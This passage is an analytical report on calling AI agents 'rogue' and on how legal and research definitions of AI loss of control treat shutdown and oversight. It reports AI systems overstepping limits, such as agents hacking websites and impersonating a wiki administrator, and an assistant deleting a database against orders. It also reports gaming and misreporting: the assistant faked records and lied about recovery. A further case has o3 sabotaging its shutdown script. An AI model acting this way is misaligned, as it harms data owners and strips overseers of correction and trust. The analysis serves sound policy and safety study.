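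The best reply to Salvaggio and to Summerfield and colleagues is also that those milder meanings don't require a mind. Sailors call a wave rogue without thinking it has intentions, and the New Indian Express uses the word in this way when it adds that an agent "pursues without wanting". Behaviour described in neutral terms also still needs explaining. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines, but then describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German wiki and edited it under a name that looked like its administrator's, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. We can ask why the agents did this without claiming that they meant to deceive anybody.

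The agents' written reasoning is imperfect evidence for the answer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution with incidents where the evidence is mainly such text, because it may not reflect the process that produced the behaviour. The essayist Rao gives the example of Isaac Asimov's robot Cutie, who keeps a space station running perfectly because of an entirely false religion. A system can act competently on a story that gets the causes wrong, and Rao thinks that both the agents and the people who interpreted the Hugging Face incident could have made this kind of mistake.

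### Does the word let companies off?

The other common objection is that the word "rogue" gives companies a way out of their responsibility. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, says it does this by implying that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited. He was writing about OpenAI's agents that got into government databases. According to the newspaper reports he cites, the agents had routine data-collection tasks and resorted to hacking when they had trouble with the websites. He sees no sign that OpenAI had forbidden hacking, and if it hadn't, the agents broke no rule. He also suggests, without direct evidence, that OpenAI wanted to see whether they would hack.

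Others make the same complaint about the July break-in. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Scientific American, adding that talk of "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions behind the incident. Dooms, writing for the Brussels university VUB, thinks that human-like language protects serious technical blunders from scrutiny and even wins OpenAI admiration. If these critics mean that the agents did only what people asked, their argument is weaker, because the rules of the test excluded the attack. But the agents broke those rules without anyone noticing for days, which also reflects on the company that wrote them.

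Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, describes a more general pattern, which she calls "responsibility laundering". She told The Indian Express that companies shift responsibility elsewhere by switching between two descriptions of the same technology. When the harm is spectacular, they call the system autonomous and surprising, and present themselves as worried stewards. When the harm is mundane, they call it a mere tool that a customer misused. Molnar adds that if only the builders can understand a technology, only they can credibly define its risks.

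The strongest evidence on the other side is that people who use the word also demand that humans be held responsible. Krueger, who uses it more freely than almost anyone, wants prosecutors to consider charging those who build such systems with endangerment. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that could expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide to the bill by the law firm Dickinson Wright, uses the phrase "go rogue" but warns companies that blaming the software won't work. One large AI provider's new terms, the firm also points out, make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, so the provider has shifted responsibility by contract without needing the word "rogue".

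English law once blamed objects. When an object caused a death, a coroner's jury could declare it a deodand, forfeit to God. According to The New Indian Express, a jury at Sonning did this to a railway locomotive on Christmas Eve 1841 and valued it at £1,000. Parliament abolished the practice five years later, and eight days after that it gave the families of the dead a right to sue the company. Lawyers today start from the later rule. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) quotes Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, as saying at a discussion in Washington, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company".

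The objection has more force in criminal law, which usually requires a guilty state of mind. The panellists warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful, and "it acted on its own" could be a real defence. That defence helps much less in a negligence case, where the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a recognised injury. A company that has said publicly that its agents go rogue would struggle to argue that it had no reason to take precautions.

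The Indian Express reports that Narayanan and Kapoor propose making companies responsible for harm their agents do, even when nobody intended it. This would cover agents a company runs internally during development and testing as well as released products. That matters because the July agents were not a product, and Keith reports that product liability applies only if the AI system qualifies as one. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that liability for breaking basic safety rules would give companies a reason to invest in controls. If a company followed every rule and its agents still broke into a hospital, it would have to pay if it were responsible for all harm, but perhaps not if it were liable only for breaking rules. Under either approach, "we could have switched it off at any time" is a poor defence, because the company is admitting that it had the means to prevent the harm and didn't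 use them.

### "Feral", "genie" and other substitutes

In *Is AI becoming feral?*, the Oxford scholars Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez suggest replacing "rogue" with "feral", meaning something that was once tame, slipped out of control and became worse than wild. Their example is the goats that people brought to islands, which escaped and ate the vegetation. "Feral" has an advantage over "rogue" because a feral goat once had an owner, so the word draws attention to who let it out. It also allows for control to be regained. They describe printing as feral during the Reformation, when pamphlets spread revolt that no printer had planned, until King James I brought the English Bible under royal oversight.

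But a printing press does nothing by itself. Ravetz and colleagues use "feral" to describe a whole technology and its effects on society, and hardly anything on that scale can be switched off. They warn that hurried attempts at control can make a feral system more dangerous, which may be good advice about an industry but would be odd advice for an engineer watching one agent attack a server.

"Genie" fits single agents better. In their essay, Raghavan and Schneier compare agents to a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded, to the regret of the person who made it. In one of their examples, an agent gets someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose measuring a "genie coefficient", meaning how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Unlike "rogue" or "feral", this could in principle be expressed as a number, without anyone having to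 decide whether the agent intended anything.

The genie comparison works less well for agents that break explicit instructions. The gym agent did what its user said, as a genie follows the words of a wish, but Yue's agent ignored what she said. Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) uses a different image, calling AI attacks "leaks, not heists". Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, thinks that a persistent model without safeguards was bound to find the holes in its containment. That puts the attention on the holes, as Higgins and Dooms would want. However, an attack in which hundreds of agents shared their findings on a message board is hard to see as a leak. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* finds both "went rogue" and "only did what they were rewarded for" too limited, and asks instead why OpenAI was running so many agents in an environment that could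 not contain them.

Raghavan and Schneier mention a genie story about stopping, that of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house. In Goethe's poem, the broom does exactly what he ordered, but he has forgotten the word that would stop it. Their coefficient would measure how far the flood is from what the apprentice wanted, but not whether he could stop the broom.

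## How do official and technical definitions of loss of control treat shutdown?

Under some government and research definitions, a working off switch rules out a loss of control, and under others it makes no difference. The definitions differ on whose control counts, which abilities have to fail, and whether it matters that someone later regains them. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", for example, the apprentice can neither direct the enchanted broom nor stop it, but the sorcerer always could, and he stops it when he comes home. Whether the broom was out of control depends on how a definition treats those three points.

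### The official wordings

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, uses "loss of control" for the risks that arise when people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which the companies it covers must assess and mitigate.

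*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also quotes the Code's next sentence, which says that such risks may come from deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals modified, among other sources. Every source listed is a possible behavior or trait of a model. The list does not include human inattention, although the word "may" does not rule it out.

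The International AI Safety Report, produced by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more narrowly. In its 2025 edition, people have lost control when at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, has almost the same condition about regaining control. Experts who met in Shanghai that year left this condition out, but required that the systems pose "catastrophic and existential risks". The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report discusses loss of control under the heading of malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

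The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a more practical threshold, which Hindustan Times paraphrases as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) warns that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The UN released the report on 1 July, ten days before the agents first took data from Hugging Face.

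A 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. The definition doesn't mention shutdown, though an operator who can shut down a system presumably has one way of constraining it.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, a year before Hawley's liability bill with Chris Murphy. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. A scenario qualifies if an AI system does any one of seven things:

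- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms"
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

California's Senate Bill 53, now law, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of advanced AI must identify, respond to and report. The duty applies only to incidents above a threshold of severity. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, says the Hugging Face break-in probably fell below that threshold and those of similar laws in Illinois and New York.

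*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. This definition is about outcomes rather than the model, which is the focus of the EU's definition.

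### "Direct, modify, or shut down"

The word "or" in the EU definition is ambiguous, and the ambiguity affects whether an AI system that can be switched off can count as out of control. If an insurance policy covers losing the ability to see, hear or walk, a policyholder who goes blind can claim even if they can still hear and walk. But if a doctor says that a stroke has taken away a patient's ability to speak, read or write, we understand that the patient can't do any of them.

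Let D, M and S stand for people being able to reliably direct, modify and shut down the model. On the insurer's reading, people have lost control if they have lost any one of these abilities:

not D, or not M, or not S

On the doctor's reading, they have lost control only if they have lost all three:

not D, and not M, and not S

Each ability is either present or absent, so there are eight possible combinations. Seven of them count as a loss of control on the insurer's reading, and one does on the doctor's. If the off switch works reliably, S is present and four combinations remain. Three of these are still a loss of control on the insurer's reading, but none is on the doctor's. The doctor's reading must therefore be right for "but we could have shut it down" to rebut a claim of loss of control.

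The Code's list of sources supports the insurer's reading. It includes, for example, resistance to goal modification, which mainly threatens people's ability to modify the model. There would be little reason to list this separately if loss of control meant losing all three abilities. The Code's purpose also supports this reading, because a company that assessed only the risk of losing all three at once could ignore a model that followed instructions well but prevented people from shutting it down.

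But the insurer's reading can also be far too broad. When a company publishes a model's weights, anybody can download and run them. The United Nations panel's report notes that the company then cannot monitor how people use the model or revoke their access to it. Nobody can shut down every copy. If losing the ability to shut down "a model" were enough, publishing weights would arguably be a loss of control, even if each copy did exactly what its user asked. Few people use the phrase that way. The difficulty comes partly from the word "model", which could mean all the copies or just one, and each user can still shut down the copy running on their own computer.

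Hindustan Times's version of the UN panel's threshold puts "or" after "cannot". It most naturally means that people must have lost every ability it lists, just as people who say they can't swim, ski or skate usually mean that they can't do any of the three. But this is a newspaper's paraphrase, so its grammar is weak evidence of what the panel meant.

The word "reliably" matters as much as "or". Whether an operator can reliably stop an agent depends on what would happen on other occasions, including at night and when the agent is doing something the operator hasn't thought of. Stopping it once doesn't establish this, because someone may have happened to be watching, and one disobeyed instruction doesn't prove that an agent is generally unreliable. A single event is some evidence, but the definitions that refer to reliability leave open how much is enough.

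### One deleted database

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a real case from 2025. People had repeatedly and explicitly told an AI coding assistant not to change anything during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, but it deleted a live database. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion. When questioned, it falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery.

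A simpler, imagined version makes the definitions easier to compare. In this version, a coding agent deletes a company's live database against instructions. The operator notices immediately and ends the process within a minute, and the agent doesn't try to hide its action or resist being stopped.

| Definition | Is it a loss of control? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if losing one ability is enough; no, if people must lose all three | The operator failed to direct the agent but could shut it down |
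| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | No | The operator had a clear path to regaining control, and took it |
| UN panel, as Hindustan Times paraphrases it | Probably not | The operator could stop the agent |
| RAND | Probably not | Losing one company's database is rarely catastrophic |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Yes, on the most natural reading | The agent acted against its instructions |
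| California's Senate Bill 53 | Probably not a reportable incident | The harm is smaller than in the Hugging Face break-in, which IAPS thinks fell below the threshold |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No, if the company can restore the data; otherwise perhaps | Whether the operator can reverse the outcome |

The answers differ because the definitions cover different things, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill mostly covers what the system did. Once the agent has deleted the database against instructions, it has met the first condition, and stopping it a minute later doesn't change that. The bill separates its seven items with semicolons and attaches the closing words about harm to humanity only to the last, which suggests that the deletion counts even without such harm. A defender of the agent's developer might argue that "otherwise" implies the first six items are examples of such harm,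 so the closing words apply to all seven and the deletion doesn't count.

The International AI Safety Report's 2025 definition depends on whether people have a clear path to regaining control. The off switch is decisive here, since pressing it is about as clear a path as there could be. The definition also refers to "anyone's" control, so it would not cover a case in which criminals stole a model and used it successfully for fraud. The developer would have lost control of the model, but the criminals would be in control of it.

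Under RAND's definition and California's law, the size of the harm matters, so an off switch affects whether a case qualifies by limiting the damage. In the imagined case, the agent had already deleted everything by the time the operator reacted. If the database had held a hospital's only record of its patients' allergies, that same minute might have been enough for a disaster, even with the same operator and switch.

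Under Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition, a recent backup may matter more than an off switch, because ending the process prevents further deletions but doesn't restore the records already deleted. However, the "or" in their wording is again ambiguous. An operator who can't restore the data may still be able to prevent the agent from doing anything else, and it isn't clear whether being unable to reverse one outcome is enough to count as loss of control.

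The definitions differ more sharply in two other cases. In the first, a system tries to prevent its own shutdown but people can still stop it. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky AI behaviour, ran such a test, in which models overwrote a shutdown command while solving maths problems. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 early trials, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model. The sabotage fits the bill's item about subverting shutdown mechanisms. It doesn't fit the International AI Safety Report's 2025 definition, because the model was in a sandbox and the researchers could rerun the trial at any time.

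The opposite case is an obedient agent that nobody can stop. Suppose a man tells an agent to collect weather data indefinitely, then loses the only password to the server it runs on. The agent keeps collecting data, but he can no longer direct, modify or shut it down. On either reading of the EU definition, he has lost control of it, at least until someone finds the server. Yet the agent has not disobeyed, changed its rules, interfered with any shutdown mechanism or harmed anyone, so the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, whose definition is the broadest in most respects, doesn't seem to cover it.

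Some of this variety is reasonable, because the documents have different purposes. A long list of misbehaviour is useful if the Department of Energy is to find out how AI systems misbehave. Emergency planners at RAND have less reason to think about a deleted database, which a company's engineers can deal with. But a verdict reached under one definition can mislead people in another setting. A company might truthfully say that an incident was not a reportable loss of control in California, and readers might take this to mean that the company had control of its agent throughout.

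### When nobody uses the switch

The International AI Safety Report, as cited by Barrett and colleagues, distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, an AI system undermines human control. In the passive form, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The off switch may still work in the passive form, but nobody is paying enough attention to know when to use it, or people may have come to depend on the system too much to turn it off.

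Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make a similar distinction between losing control *of* an AI and losing control *to* it. They compare the second to the early Soviet Union, where people supported Bolshevik promises of peace and land and then gradually ceded property and free speech to the party. The comparison is imperfect because the party also used force, but it illustrates a loss with no obvious moment at which anyone should have intervened.

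It is hard to say whether a passive loss of control meets the 2025 condition that there be "no clear path to regaining control". There is a clear path in the sense that somebody could switch the system off immediately, but in another sense the path isn't clear if doing so would stop a country's hospitals and payment systems from working. A definition that depends on whether a path exists needs some account of how much harm taking that path may cause.

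Writers also disagree about whether a loss of control is bad in itself. Barrett and colleagues cite one view that it is a psychological harm, which people should prevent whatever else happens. More commonly, writers treat it as a dangerous condition that may or may not lead to harm. Someone who turns off an agent before it does any damage has shortened a harm on the first view and prevented one on the second.

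### How engineers use the phrase elsewhere

Stix and colleagues looked at how other industries define loss of control and found no agreement there either. In cybersecurity, it can mean that someone has gained unauthorised access to personal information. In defence, it can mean that an adversary has gained control of a weapon, or that information has been lost or stolen. They concluded that none of these meanings transfers easily to AI, where the system that causes the loss may itself be choosing what to do.

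In car safety, loss of control can refer to a vehicle rotating so that it leaves the driver's intended path, and in aviation to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. A driver can lose control in this sense even when the brakes work.

STAMP, a method engineers use in safety-critical industries, leads to a similar conclusion about the deleted database. As Barrett and colleagues explain, a controller tries to keep a system within limits called safety constraints, and loses control when the system operates outside them. If "the agent must not change the live database" was such a constraint, the deletion was a loss of control, and stopping the agent was the first step in regaining control. On this definition, loss of control is a fairly ordinary event that can last a minute, and Stix and colleagues want to avoid treating it that way for AI.

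### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix and colleagues worry that if people call every disobedient agent a loss of control, they will be "crying wolf" and the public will stop listening. They propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
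- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as with human extinction.

They include deviation on the list but don't regard it as loss of control. Their examples are the deleted database of 2025 and a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without permission when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. By this account, the imagined agent deviated, but its operator never lost control of it.

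The degrees differ in severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, meaning both to prevent the AI system from taking further harmful actions and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, rather than standing the fallen ones up again.

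An off switch directly affects the first part of persistence but may not affect the second. If an agent has released a computer worm, for example, ending the agent's process doesn't stop the worm from spreading. The measure excludes repair, so a deleted database doesn't count as more persistent if there is no backup. Once the operator has stopped the agent, the damage is no longer spreading. The backup would matter under the definition by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which includes reversing outcomes.

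Stix and colleagues' concept of bounded loss of control shows most clearly that, in their view, people can lose control of a system they are still able to switch off. In their CyberChain Reaction scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The AI can be stopped in this scenario, so the important question is how difficult and disruptive stopping it is.

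Stix and colleagues arrived at these degrees by reading 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions: those in the EU Code, the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They took half of the estimates from existing work on the same or a similar disaster and made rough calculations for the other half.

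Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction and count as strict loss of control. The other eight are bounded and include two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure and a war. None is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer from this that researchers don't use "loss of control" to cover the kinds of things AI systems had done by 2025.

That inference is weak, because people who write scenarios about the future of AI tend to choose disasters, since those are worth warning about. Their second argument is stronger, at least for the EU definition. Under the Code, a systemic risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market" and be able to spread at scale. A single deleted database falls far short of that standard. So although they accept that the insurer's reading of "or" is literally possible, they think the Code's drafters probably did not mean to include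 deviations.

### What the Apollo scale measures

Stix and colleagues place the 12 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100, using economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. The formula is:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of one dollar scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, their figure for the worst case, scores 100. They take the line between deviation and loss of control from a risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The logarithm of 1.4 × 10⁹ is about 9.15 and that of 5.5 × 10¹⁴ is about 14.74, so the threshold scores:

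100 × 9.15 / 14.74 ≈ 62

The scores are easy to misread because the scale is logarithmic. Making an event ten times as costly adds only about 7 points. A loss of $1 million scores 41, about two-thirds of the threshold score, but is less than a thousandth of the threshold in dollars. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion and scores 71, so no scenario is near the threshold.

The choice of threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million, which would score about 54, for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an agent shut down a power station and caused $500 million of damage, the incident would count as a national-level event under the lower threshold but as a deviation under the higher one. Stix and colleagues say none of their boundaries is meant to be exact.

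The graph also uses the same number for both axes, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in off switches. Few of the scenario descriptions include how hard the harm would be to interrupt, so Stix and colleagues used each scenario's estimated cost to score both severity and persistence. The graph therefore can't show whether one disaster would be easier to stop than another.

Two invented cases show that the persistence score can fail to reflect how hard a system is to stop. In the first, a trading agent destroys $20 billion in a minute before an operator shuts it down. It scores 70 for severity and therefore 70 for persistence, although it was easy to stop. In the second, a program copies itself onto home computers around the world and nobody can remove it, but it does only $1 million of damage. It scores 41 on both. If persistence means what Stix and colleagues say it means,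 the second case should have a much higher persistence score than the first.

They defend the shortcut by noting that longer blackouts, recessions and heatwaves tend to cost more, and they consider the two measurements roughly equivalent for the 12 scenarios they plotted. That may be right for a pandemic or a war, but the argument about the 2026 incidents is largely about events whose severity might not rise with their persistence, so it would be better to measure persistence separately for those. The time from an agent's first harmful act to its last would be a crude measure, but investigators could often get it from logs.

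### Warning levels from 0 to 5

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead grade the risk using a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War, when analysts listed what an enemy would do before an attack and then watched for those actions. An "indicator" is a behaviour that could signal progress towards a loss of control, and an "indication" is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Of their seven indicators, only self-preserving behaviour is directly about shutdown. The others are scheming, manipulation, deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

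The indications then determine a warning level:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several real uses, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency and sophistication |
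| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; systems actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms, including containment, are fundamentally compromised; corrective measures don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

The lower levels depend mainly on how widespread the behaviour is, not on whether anyone can stop it. Operators might halt every disobedient agent within a minute, and the level could still rise from 2 to 3 if agents kept disobeying in the same way at different companies. This is sensible in a warning system, whose users want to know about a pattern before somebody fails to stop an agent. But a high level doesn't by itself show that people have already lost control, because failed corrective measures appear only at level 5.

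The imagined deletion, as an isolated incident in real use, belongs at level 2. The real deletion is harder to place. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in it (deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming), and the assistant also concealed a deletion that had done measurable harm. The incident therefore meets three of the four criteria in the first part of level 4. If any one criterion is enough, one deleted database put the world at "severe" in 2025, but not if all four are necessary, because such incidents weren't widespread. The schema separates the criteria with semicolons, so it is unclear which reading is meant, as with the EU's "or".

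The February report does not assign a current level. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put three of the summer's incidents at level 2, because they had spread from testing to real systems and all showed the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources.

The schema also sets a threshold for "reversible intervention". Below the threshold, people can still prevent escalation with established safety mechanisms, but above it they cannot restore the system to a safe state "without destructive measures". These measures might include switching the system off for good or wiping the servers it runs on. So above the threshold, people may still have a working off switch, but they can no longer correct the system and keep using it.

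## What does being in control require besides an off switch?

Most definitions of loss of control list abilities that people can lose, without explaining what it means to be in control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap by defining control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably.

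In this definition, a goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, and each condition rules something out. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever people do. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating gets what they wanted but wasn't in control, because they couldn't win reliably. Someone who sets out to travel faster than light isn't in control either, because physics makes that impossible.

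On this account, control is mainly about whether people get what they want, and commanding a machine is only one way to do that. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. Similarly, an operator who can switch off an AI agent controls whether it runs, but may still not get what they wanted from it, such as fixed code or booked flights.

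### The four requirements

Chin and colleagues argue that being in control requires the ability to set and change goals, a working control loop, a wide enough range of responses, and sub-goals that serve the main goal.

People need to be able to change their goals because some goals will turn out to be impossible or unwise. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight, or cancel the trip if the weather at the destination is dangerous. Giving up a small goal lets the tourist keep a larger one, such as having a holiday or staying alive. An off switch helps with this because it lets people abandon what an agent was doing. Without one, an organisation may be unable to change its mind, for example if it has automated a process on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. After stopping the agent, somebody still has to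 come up with a new plan.

The control loop consists of repeated sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the target, turns the heating on or off, and then takes another reading. An off switch is a way of intervening, so it is useful only if the sensing and deciding work. In 2018 one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path, so it did not recognise in time that the car needed to brake.

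People can also recognize a danger and still make a bad decision. Before the space shuttle Challenger took off on a cold morning in 1986, engineers had warned that its rubber seals could fail at low temperatures. Managers under pressure to keep to a schedule launched it anyway, and everyone on board died. This is a clear example of an off switch going unused, since NASA could have called off the launch.

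Good decisions also depend on understanding the system being controlled. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who studied control in machines and living things, argued that a good regulator must have a model of whatever it regulates. An operator who wrongly believes that a hacking agent can't get out of its test environment may see every alert and still not shut it down.

The third requirement, from Ashby's 1956 "law of requisite variety", is that a controller's range of responses must match the range of disturbances it faces. A heater that is adequate for an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however powerful the heater. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. In 2014, for example, the Swiss air force flew only during office hours and had to call on the French and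 Italians when an incident happened outside them. An off switch has the same weakness if nobody is on duty to use it at night.

Even with somebody always on duty, an off switch offers only two responses, letting the agent run and stopping it. Suppose an agent can get into four kinds of situation, and the best responses to them are:

- leaving it alone
- correcting its instructions
- taking away one of its permissions
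- stopping it

An operator who has only an off switch can respond well in two of the four cases. In the other two, they must either put up with the fault or lose the agent's work. Barrett and colleagues therefore list emergency shutdown as an extreme measure among several. Operators can also change an AI's standing instructions, add safeguards to the interface through which other software uses it, or bring in another AI to manage it.

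Variety also affects what happens after a shutdown. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It reduced its workforce, then admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. If it had switched the assistants off before it rehired, their bad answers would have stopped, but fewer people would have been left to help customers. An off switch that works perfectly may therefore still be too disruptive to use, which is why Chin and colleagues advise organisations to keep a fallback for any work they hand to an AI.

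The last requirement, aligned sub-goals, matters whenever one party works through another. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to deliver the parcels, or at least to want something that leads them to do so. If a driver steals a full lorry, the steering and brakes still work and the driver controls the lorry, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. Stopping the lorry would halt the theft, but it wouldn't make the driver honest. Similarly, if an operator stops a misaligned agent and restarts it unchanged on the same task, it will probably cause the same trouble again.

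Chin and colleagues point out that enforcing alignment usually reduces variety, so making the driver, or the agent, as obedient as possible can prevent the job from getting done. If a driver must never leave the planned route, the parcels won't arrive when a road closes. The company therefore has to give the driver some freedom, and that freedom also makes the theft possible.

### Control of what, and by whom?

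Chin and colleagues express part of their account as a function, *f*, that takes a goal and the means of achieving it. The function returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the means are reliable enough. For an off switch that works, the results might be:

*f*(the agent stops when we say so, off switch) = yes

*f*(the agent does only what we asked, off switch) = no

Whether the operators are in control depends on the goal in question. They can be in control with respect to one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. For example, a company can get the result it wanted without controlling each step.

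This is what Chin and colleagues mean when they say that control comes in levels, and they use the Titanic as an example. If the iceberg had ruptured only four of the ship's watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments, but the ship would have stayed afloat and probably reached New York. It ruptured five, and the ship sank. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, all the passengers would probably have reached New York, though late. A loss at one level need not lead to a loss at the next, but the Titanic had too little in reserve to prevent it.

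Their other claim is that control is relative to someone. The captain of the Titanic lost his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage but still got to America. To see why this matters for off switches, suppose a developer leaves an agent running in a test over a weekend. On Friday night the agent escapes its test environment, breaks into a company that manages bookings for dental clinics, and deletes Monday's appointments. The company notices on Saturday and changes its passwords to shut the agent out, but doesn't know whose agent it was. On Monday it traces the agent and phones the developer, who ends the process within a minute. By then, patients are arriving at clinics that aren't expecting them.

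| Party | What it controlled | What it did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the agent ran, once somebody decided to stop it | What the agent did between Friday and Monday |
| Booking company | Access to its own servers, from Saturday | Whether the agent ran; whether it attacked anyone else |
| Patients and the wider public | Which clinic to use | Whether their appointments survived; whether the developer was running such a test |

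The developer could have stopped the agent at any time, but the patients had no way to notice it, or to stop it if they had. The booking company was in between. It lost control of its servers on Friday and regained it on Saturday, but it could never stop the agent itself.

The public has some power, because voters can press for laws about how developers test agents. In this control loop, the public senses a problem through the news, decides through elections and parliaments, and intervenes through regulators. But the loop takes months or years, so a new law might protect next year's dental patients but would come too late for Monday's patients. Chin and colleagues give elections as an example of a system that responds at fixed intervals to a world that changes continuously.

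The developer's switch could have been useful to the others. If the developer had published an emergency number and staffed it at weekends, and the company had known whom to ring, the agent might have stopped on Saturday. The switch would then have been part of the company's means of protecting itself, even though the developer operated it. This kind of control depends on the developer's goodwill, because a developer that wanted its test results badly enough might ignore the call.

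### Accidents as failures of control

The safety-engineering method STAMP treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers use its companion technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for ways a system could leave its safety limits. They list the commands a controller can give and ask how each might lead to danger. Barrett and colleagues explain that a command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller may fail to give it when necessary, give it when unnecessary, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.

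Barrett and colleagues tried out their version of the method on an imaginary AI agent that monitors chats for a national intelligence agency and flags possible bomb threats. The four questions can be put to that agent's off switch as follows:

| Kind of unsafe command | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Not given when necessary | The agent starts flagging jokes as threats, and nobody stops it |
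| Given when unnecessary | Staff stop a healthy agent after a false alarm, and a real threat goes unread |
| Given at the wrong time | Staff stop the agent after armed police have already set out for an innocent person's house |
| Kept in force for the wrong time | Staff restart the agent before they have found the fault |

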